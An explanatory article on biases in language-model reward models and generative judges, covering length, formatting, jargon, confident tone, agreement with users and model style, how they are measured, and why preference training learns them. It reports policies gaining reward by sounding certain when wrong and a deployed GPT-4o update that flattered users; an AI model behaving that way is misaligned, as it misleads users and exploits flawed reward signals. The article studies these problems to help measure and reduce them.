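# Biases in reward models, and whether judges without a reward head avoid them

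## What is a reward head, and what can replace it?

A reward model is a language model that developers train on human preferences to rate answers to prompts. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a model can learn to predict their choices. Developers then use these predictions in place of human judgments to train or select another language model, called the policy.

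*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes how such preference data are collected. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so some of what a reward model learns from them is individual taste. In later work, a stronger language model often replaces the human labellers.

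Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward; the policy itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective is

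$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is the prompt, y the policy's answer, r the reward, and π_ref a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. With either use, a fault in the reward model can pass into the answers that users get.

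### From choices to a score

People's choices come in pairs, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a number for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that every answer has a score and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

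If one answer has score 2 and the other score 1, the difference is 1 and the first is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same probability. A single score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

To train the model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the choice people actually made:

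$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if people chose the answer with score 2, and 1.31 if they chose the other one. The loss doesn't depend on why people chose an answer, so any property of the text that helps predict the choice will lower it.

The number r comes from the reward head. A language model turns a text into hidden states, one long vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and normally multiplies the latest vector by a large matrix to get a probability for every possible next token. In a scalar reward model a much smaller layer takes the place of that matrix. In the standard design, for which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints the code, it is a single vector u:

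$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

Here h(x,y) is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt and answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a large set of human-annotated comparisons, describes the same arrangement on top of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some papers call the layer a value head, and some replace the single linear map with a small network of two or three layers.

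The head usually starts from random values, and training adjusts it together with the language model underneath. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so a linear head has only about 4,096 weights. Nearly everything that a scalar reward model has learned about answers must therefore be in the billions of weights below the head. A judge without a head has those weights too, which is reason for some caution about blaming the head for biases.

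Judges can also be pointwise, scoring each answer separately, or pairwise, taking two answers together and picking one. Scalar reward models are usually pointwise, but Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, also trained a pairwise one, whose head produces a single number for the question and both answers together. On their text-creation data, the pairwise model agreed with the human choice about as often as the pointwise one (69.2% of cases versus 69.4%).

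This matters more in practice for judges that answer in words. A pairwise judge can hardly rate a single answer alone, and its verdict may depend on which answer comes first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, therefore have their judge grade every answer from 1 to 10, even when the prompt contains several, and they shuffle the answers before each run.

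### Two choices, four designs

Ye and colleagues built Con-J, a judge that writes a rationale and names the better answer. They claim that it is highly robust against bias "without the need for an additional reward head". Con-J differs from a judge with a reward head in two ways, because it lacks the head and also writes reasons. Either change could explain the claimed robustness, and a developer can make one without the other.

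| Design | Reward head | Rationale | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | yes | no | a linear map on the last hidden state |
| Critique-out-Loud | yes | yes | a head, after the model has written a critique |
| Verdict-token reward, implicit reward | no | no | the probability of the word "Yes", or the change in the answer's own probability |
| Generative judge | no | yes | the verdict or grade at the end of a written judgment |

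The rationale itself affects accuracy, at least. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had no reward head and no training as a judge, with and without reasoning before its verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy from 52.25% to 67.75% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about general instructions, and from 60.60% to 75.18% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. Part of that gain may be due to voting, since each verdict with reasoning was the majority of 32 samples.

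Training closed most of the gap. A scalar reward model, a trained judge without a rationale, and the best trained judge with a rationale all scored 73 to 74% on the held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

Comparisons in this field often change the underlying model as well as the head and the rationale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* put its reward head on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, failed to get a good generative judge from the same model, and switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. A difference between those two judges could come from the head, the rationale or the base model.

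### A critique before the head

Critique-out-Loud keeps the head and adds the words. In this design, which Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, introduced, the model retains its original vocabulary matrix next to the reward head. It first writes a critique c of the answer, and the head then scores the answer with the critique in view. With a linear head:

$$c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,y), \qquad r = u \cdot h(x,y,c)$$

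Training takes three steps. First, the model learns to imitate critiques written by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Second, it writes its own critiques of all the training answers. Third, the head learns from these critiques with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the model continues training on critique writing so that it does not lose the skill. The second step matters because the head receives only the model's own critiques in use. When Ankner and colleagues trained the head on the larger model's critiques instead, the 8-billion-parameter version's win rate in best-of-16 selection dropped by 3.31 percentage points.

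Adding the critique raised average RewardBench accuracy by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion, compared with a reward head alone on the same base model. The gains in best-of-16 selection were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points. Some of these gains may come from extra teaching, because the model with critiques learned from a stronger model's explanations, while the model without them saw only the stronger model's choices. *MM-RLHF* (2025) applies the same design to models that also handle images. Training the critiques on annotators' short notes gave no significant improvement, and the researchers trained on enriched versions of the notes.

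### Scores without a head

The simplest replacement for the head is a question. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, put "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the answer and use the probability of "Yes" as the score:

$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{question})$$

Training is ordinary next-word prediction, with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. This verdict-token reward lies closer to a reward head than it seems. The vocabulary matrix has one row for each token, and if u_Yes and u_No are the rows for the two words, then

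$$\log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

which is again a linear map on the last hidden state. The vector comes from pretraining and not from a random start, and the hidden state follows an explicit question, but the arithmetic is that of a head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, accordingly class the verdict-token reward as a variant of the model with a head.

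The implicit reward departs further from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method by which Rafailov and colleagues train a policy straight on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself and takes as an answer's score how much more probable the answer has become than under the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

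The formula follows from the reinforcement-learning objective above. The policy that maximises that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β times the log ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. Any model trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a reward model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as probable gets a reward of 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.30. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Razin and colleagues found that such rewards depend more on the exact wording than a reward head's scores do.

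A generative judge writes its reasons and then its verdict. In the pairwise form,

$$(c, v) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2), \qquad v \in \{A, B\}$$

where c is the rationale and v the choice. Recent work keeps to this pattern: the prompts in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (2026) both ask for a short critique followed by A or B. A pointwise judge ends on a grade instead, such as "3 out of 5" in an example from the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

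An algorithm needs a number, and researchers get one from a judge that writes text in several ways. Liu and colleagues extract the grades and add them up over several runs. Eight runs on a ten-point scale give totals of up to 80, which allows finer distinctions than one run. Zhang and colleagues let the model write a rationale before the Yes/No question and average the probability of "Yes" over 32 rationales. Mahan and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model in reverse to calculate rewards from preference probabilities. If a judge prefers an answer to a fixed reference answer with probability p, the answer's reward exceeds the reference's by log(p/(1−p)), so a p of 0.73 gives the difference of 1 from the earlier example. Repeated runs help because the rationale can differ each time, whereas a scalar reward model without a critique always returns the same number.

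### Bias and plain error

If most of the preferred answers in a dataset are long, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Ye and colleagues use this example to explain how a scalar reward model comes to favour wordy answers. Length is here a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with being preferred in the training data but does not make an answer better. A judge has a bias when a spurious feature systematically changes its scores or verdicts while the quality of the answers stays fixed. For example, a judge is biased towards length if its scores go up when someone pads many answers with sentences that add nothing.

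Judges also make mistakes when they don't know enough, or don't check carefully enough, to tell which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues give an example from school arithmetic. Tim cancels a $60 cable package, takes Netflix for $10, and buys Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution under review overlooked the word "each", so it priced the bundle at $8 and the savings at $42 instead of $34. A conventional reward model gave this solution a correctness score of 0.999. The judge with a rationale calculated the bundle's price as $16 and gave the solution 0.0015. The conventional model's error came from missing a step, not from a misleading feature added to the text.

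Benchmark accuracy doesn't separate errors caused by bias from errors caused by lack of ability. A judge that gets better at arithmetic will score higher on RewardBench's reasoning questions even if it still prefers long answers, so Critique-out-Loud's gains don't show that it is less biased.

It can be hard to tell from a single case whether a judge favors longer answers or has misread the request. Mahan and colleagues give the example of a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer was "Dolphin and shark"; the other was a full sentence that listed sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge praised the second for its more comprehensive list. The trained judge chose the first because it named exactly two, though it too said the answer lacked depth and detail. The untrained judge may favor longer answers, or it may have missed the word "two". Finding out would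 require many pairs of answers that differ only in length.

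## Which surface features do reward models favour, and how is that measured?

Researchers have reported that reward models favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, a technical or confident tone, agreement with the user, and text that resembles the output of particular language models. The measured size of each bias depends heavily on the method used. Length has been studied the longest, and even the direction of that bias differs between older and newer reward models.

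### Length in early preference training

Policies usually write longer answers after reinforcement learning on human preferences, and researchers at first attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, WebGPT (human judgments of answers to open questions), Stack (upvotes on technical questions) and RLCD (automatically generated dialogue preferences). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

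"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) separates the effect of length from other features by sorting a model's answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after reinforcement learning within each bucket. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before reinforcement learning.

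They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly L tokens gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. On WebGPT, the policy trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the real reward model won 58%. On RLCD, the policy trained on the formula did slightly better, winning 64% of comparisons to the other's 63%.

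Language models standing in for human annotators judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers. But that can't fully explain the results, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer texts on WebGPT (141 tokens, against 118 with the formula) and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped, because repetitive padding would have moved the policy too far from the starting model, whereas more descriptive answers would not.

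### Correlation and the paired test

The reward models in that study gave scores that correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Correlation is the cheapest way to look for a bias, since it needs only a set of existing answers and their scores. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the corresponding figure is a difference between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y) \mid \text{feature}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y) \mid \text{no feature}\,]$$

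Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can overstate length bias, because the two groups can differ in other ways, such as how much information they contain. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each correct fact, regardless of length. If the long answers in a dataset contain five correct facts on average and the short ones three, the long answers' average score will be two points higher. This looks like length bias, but padding a short answer with empty sentences would not raise its score.

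A paired test compares two versions of the same answer, y⁺ with the feature and y⁻ without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\,]$$

The difference in reward between two versions of a text is the causal effect of a feature if nothing else differs between them. In practice, a language model usually writes the versions, and it changes more than the researcher asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate this problem using film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel, then measured the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be zero. One misspelled review, beginning "It wsa great", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points.

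The researchers fix this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o turns the first rewrite back into a review that starts with a vowel, and they compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. The second rewrite, now correctly spelled, also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the whole dataset, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimates from both simpler methods moved away from zero.

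The method assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. Both assumptions are plausible for spelling. They are harder to defend for length, because a rewriter tends to add content when it lengthens an answer and to cut content when it shortens one.

Reber and colleagues applied the test to several leading reward models and found that the plain difference between averages gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. They conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. This weakens the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 as evidence of bias. It is a weaker objection to the bucket analysis, which shows where the policy's gain in reward came from but not whether the longer answers were also more informative.

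Pooling answers to different prompts also distorts the measured link between length and reward, because answers to some prompts need to be long and also tend to receive high rewards, whether or not the reward model favours length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions. The absolute correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 when all answers were pooled and 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The smaller figure is the relevant one for best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

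### Length in newer reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) combined the double rewrite with human judgments. The study tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. It made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. The study reports each model's skew, which is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. It also reports the miscalibration rate, which is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. The human skew serves as a baseline because a rewrite can make an answer better or worse.

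The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. Most of the gap therefore comes from people's dislike of the longer versions, which the models did not share. The human baseline is somewhat unreliable, because the agreement figures imply that all three annotators agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs. The rewrites also sometimes changed the content. In a sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommended duration and names a stress hormone.

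Fein and colleagues chose school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. For each problem they took a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length, about 180 words, and had a language model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

| Reward model | Correct answer preferred, short version | Correct answer preferred, padded version |
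|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of equal length, but it strongly favoured padded answers. The four newer models could distinguish them, but they marked padded answers down. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. Penalising padding is reasonable, but the penalty can outweigh correctness. Because the researchers used a single rewrite, some of the penalty may be for clumsy writing or other changes that came with the padding.

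A positive correlation between score and length can hide a bias against padding. Padding correct mathematics answers lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 points, yet its scores on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, correlate with length at +0.37, which looks like the usual preference for long answers. The two results come from different kinds of questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer who saw only the correlation might add a length penalty to a model that already penalises padding too much.

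### Formatting

Another common method splits an existing benchmark by a feature. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this with RewardBench in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They separated the pairs in which the better answer has more of a feature than the worse one from the pairs in which it has less. FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, picked the better answer in 90.8% of pairs when that answer had more exclamation marks and in 71.1% when it had fewer. For the number of paragraphs, the figures were 93.2% and 75.6%.

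INF, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, showed a smaller gap for exclamation marks (97.9% against 90.7%). Like correlations, these gaps don't establish that the feature caused the difference, because the two groups contain different questions and one group may be harder.

RM-Bench is a benchmark that tests how sensitive reward models are to style. In its easy part the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard part the worse answer does. Shinoda and colleagues report that INF, a large model with near-perfect accuracy on RewardBench, fell from 92.8% on the easy part to 52.4% on the hard part, where guessing would give 50%. FsfairX fell from 88.4% to 49.8%.

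In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models preferred the more structured version of an answer, typically one with a list, in 89.5% of pairs. People preferred it about as often, and models and people disagreed on only some 15% of pairs. Judged by the models' choices alone, structure would look like the strongest of the five biases. But a preference for lists counts as a bias only if the lists don't make answers easier to use, and readers apparently thought that these did.

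### Technical, vague and confident tone

Jargon is a clearer case. Bharadwaj and colleagues had answers rewritten in specialist vocabulary, so that a sentence on exercise and blood pressure included the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models chose the jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models' near-even split indicates a bias only when compared with the human choices, because the models failed to mark down a change that most readers disliked.

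The reward models also favoured vague answers to questions about research in language processing. They preferred the version with many broad claims to the version with a few specific ones in about 61% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Three of the researchers judged these pairs because the questions needed expertise, so the human baseline is not independent of the study.

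Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond to confidence expressed in answers, without using a rewriter. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and "The answer is" in front of others. The pairs differ only in this opening, so other differences in wording can't affect the comparison. A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last.

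All five reward models broke this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, because they often preferred a wrong answer stated without hedging. When both answers were wrong, they tended to prefer the confident one. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest-ranked of the five on RewardBench 2, chose the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. A policy trained on such scores gains reward by sounding certain when it is wrong.

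### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 encouraged it. They used the reward model for best-of-n sampling from 32 answers per prompt, written by an earlier Claude model. Its choices were consistently more sycophantic than those of a version modified to resist sycophancy, and some forms of sycophancy increased with n. In direct comparisons, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake to one that corrected it.

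Newer reward models still favour answers that match the user's suggestion. Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" to questions that the reward model had already answered correctly. This restriction matters because deferring to the user is sensible when a judge can't answer the question itself. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B, a recent model, switched in 58%. These figures are bias sensitivity rates, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong once a spurious feature is added.

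Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery that involves no factual error. They used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had answers rewritten to validate the user. People chose the validating version about half the time. The reward models chose it equally often or somewhat less, but often in different pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Three commercial language models prompted as judges, with no reward head, chose the validating version in about 75% to 85% of pairs. These judges also differ from the reward models in base model and training, so the lack of a reward head may not explain the gap.

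The correlation between agreement and preference can mislead too, because users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A simple count of agreement among preferred answers would have counted these cases together with flattery.

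The best-known case in a deployed product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later, because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

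OpenAI's standard evaluations and its trials with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so it does not establish how much the user ratings contributed. It does show that adding a plausible reward can upset a balance that another reward had maintained. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the more general view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in language models, and argues that such training plays a secondary role.

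### The style of particular models

Preference datasets contain many answers written by a few families of language models, and a reward model might learn to recognise their manner. To test this, Fein and colleagues needed a number for how much a text resembles the writing of a given model m. They took the log-probability that m assigns to the answer, divided it by the answer's length in bytes, and subtracted the median of the same figure for nine other language models:

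$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m} \frac{\log P_p(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

The subtraction removes what makes a text predictable to every model, such as common phrases. A high value means the answer is typical of m in particular. The paper then correlates this value with the rewards of 4,800 answers.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute size, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. DeBERTa gave lower rewards to text typical of Gemma-2-9B, with a correlation of −0.23.

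Of the biases described here, the preference for Qwen-like answers has the weakest evidence, because that evidence is only correlational. Five reward models with different base models all favour this style. A shared bias from overlapping training data would explain that, but it would be explained equally well if the Qwen-like answers in the sample were better than the others. A paired test would need to restyle answers without changing their content, which is much harder than adding a hedge.

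### Which biases lie along a single direction

Fein and colleagues also asked whether a bias has a simple form inside the reward model. They averaged the last hidden states of padded answers and of concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then removed from each hidden state h whatever lay along that direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

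With a linear reward head u, the new score is u·h − (p·h)(u·p). The correction subtracts more from the score the more strongly the answer registers as padded, and it requires no retraining.

The method worked well for length in most of the models. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on short ones. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which better reflects its ability because it had been guessing. Skywork-Llama-8B hardly changed. Using a direction for hedging reduced the average penalty on hedged correct answers from 22.6 points to around zero.

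The method was less successful with position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics, it reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the right answer from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

The method worked poorly for agreement with the user. On general-knowledge questions, removing an agreement direction lowered the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions the model had got wrong alone, the rate at which it followed correct suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On mathematics, it followed wrong suggestions more often than before. The model apparently represents helpful and harmful agreement in much the same way, so the method cannot remove harmful agreement without also losing helpful agreement.

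Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant, on weaker evidence. A linear classifier distinguished padded from concise answers almost perfectly in four of the five reward models, and was clearly less accurate at distinguishing styles. But after they removed one direction, its accuracy on style also fell close to chance, so it is unclear whether style is harder to remove than length.

All of these tests use a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty on top of Skywork-Llama-8B's reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open factual questions. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty, and a test of length alone would not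 have detected them.

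## Why does training on preferences teach surface features?

A reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by using any property that helps predict people's choices, so it can learn to favour long answers even if nobody who labelled the data cared about length. This can happen whenever length helps the model predict choices better than it could from the content alone.

### An example with two cues

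Suppose that people always choose the better of two answers, and that a reward model has only two cues for predicting their choice. One is a rough impression of quality, which points to the chosen answer in 75% of pairs. The other is length, because the chosen answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. The cues are independent, in the sense that one errs equally often whether or not the other does. A hundred training pairs then look like this:

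| | Chosen answer is longer | Chosen answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Quality cue points to the chosen answer | 60 | 15 |
| Quality cue points to the rejected answer | 20 | 5 |

Training a reward model is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, puts it. Let q be +1 if the quality cue favours answer 1 and −1 if it favours answer 2, and let l do the same for length. The best-fitting model is

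$$r_1 - r_2 = w_q\,q + w_l\,l, \qquad w_q = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10, \qquad w_l = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Each weight is the logarithm of the odds that its cue is right. When the cues disagree, the longer answer scores higher by ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29, and the model gives it a 57% chance of being chosen. This matches the training data, where the longer answer was chosen in 20 of the 35 disagreements. Using length also lowers the average loss, from 0.56 with the quality cue alone to 0.42 with both cues.

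But the model now ranks the longer answer first in every pair, and the quality cue only changes the probability it assigns to that ranking. If the developer had balanced the training data so that the longer answer won half the time, the length weight would be ln 1 = 0 and the model would rank answers by the quality cue.

| Test pairs | Accuracy, ordinary training data | Accuracy, length balanced in training |
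|---|---|---|
| Like the ordinary training data | 80% | 75% |
| Length uninformative | 50% | 75% |
| Better answer always shorter | 0% | 75% |

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. The biased model beats the unbiased one by five points on such pairs. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the bias, and removing the bias can lower held-out accuracy.

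In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet found a similar trade-off in a real reward model. They retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after changing how much each training pair counted. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part. It also fell from 77.4% to 76.0% on RewardBench 2, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have rejected the less biased model.

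Lamparth and colleagues prove that, on a fixed set of test answers, a correction that removes a bias can produce the same scores as one that moves it to another feature or one that overcorrects, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

Length is a stronger cue in the example than in real data. According to figures from Singhal and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. A cue that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of only ln 1.5, about 0.41, which is too small to outweigh the quality cue. Three independent cues of that strength could outweigh it, because their weights add up to 1.22. Length also comes in degrees, so a small weight per word can add up to a large difference in score.

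Some surface cues predict which answer was chosen much more strongly than others. *UNMASK* (2026) searched chosen and rejected answers for patterns that separate them. Among mathematics answers, those containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being chosen. In another subset, which covered following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was statistically significant.

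### Why more data does not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, work out when a model acquires weight on spurious features. They analyse DPO, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to implicit rewards, for a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed list of features, up to a constant for each prompt. Causal features determine how good an answer is, and the rest are spurious. For each pair, Δ is the feature vector of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. As long as score differences stay small, training settles at weights w that satisfy

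$$\Sigma\,w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^{\top}]$$

With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the spurious weight is

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The numerator contains the two channels that Moya and colleagues describe. In mean bias, chosen answers have more of the spurious feature than rejected ones (μ_s ≠ 0). In correlation leakage, the spurious feature varies with the causal one (Σ_cs ≠ 0), which can give the spurious feature weight even when chosen and rejected answers have equal amounts of it on average.

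For the two-cue example, with the quality cue as c and β = 1, the formula gives weights of 0.99 for length and 0.70 for quality. The exact weights are 1.39 and 1.10. The approximation is too low because the score differences aren't small, but it correctly gives length the larger weight.

By the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, so it can be zero in special cases. Its numerator is zero when chosen answers are longer than rejected ones by exactly as much as the link between length and quality predicts. This happens, for example, if the model measures quality without error, length rises in proportion to quality, and length adds no further information about the choice. A real reward model has only imperfect signs of quality, so its spurious weight will rarely be zero.

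A larger dataset from the same source would only let the model estimate ln 4 more precisely. Moya and colleagues prove the general version of this for their setting. The error after deployment has one part that shrinks as the number of pairs grows and another that remains no matter how many pairs the developer collects. The second part depends on the spurious weights and on how far the spurious features' statistics have shifted since training.

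A small neural network behaved as the theory predicts, though its features were no longer linear. Its accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a less technical account of the same work).

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, number of employees and other details did not affect a hotel's value, but had a 0.99 correlation with it in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of test pairs with the same correlation, 74% with the correlation removed and 64% with it reversed. Unlike the two-cue model, it stayed above chance, so it had also learned something about the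 causal features.

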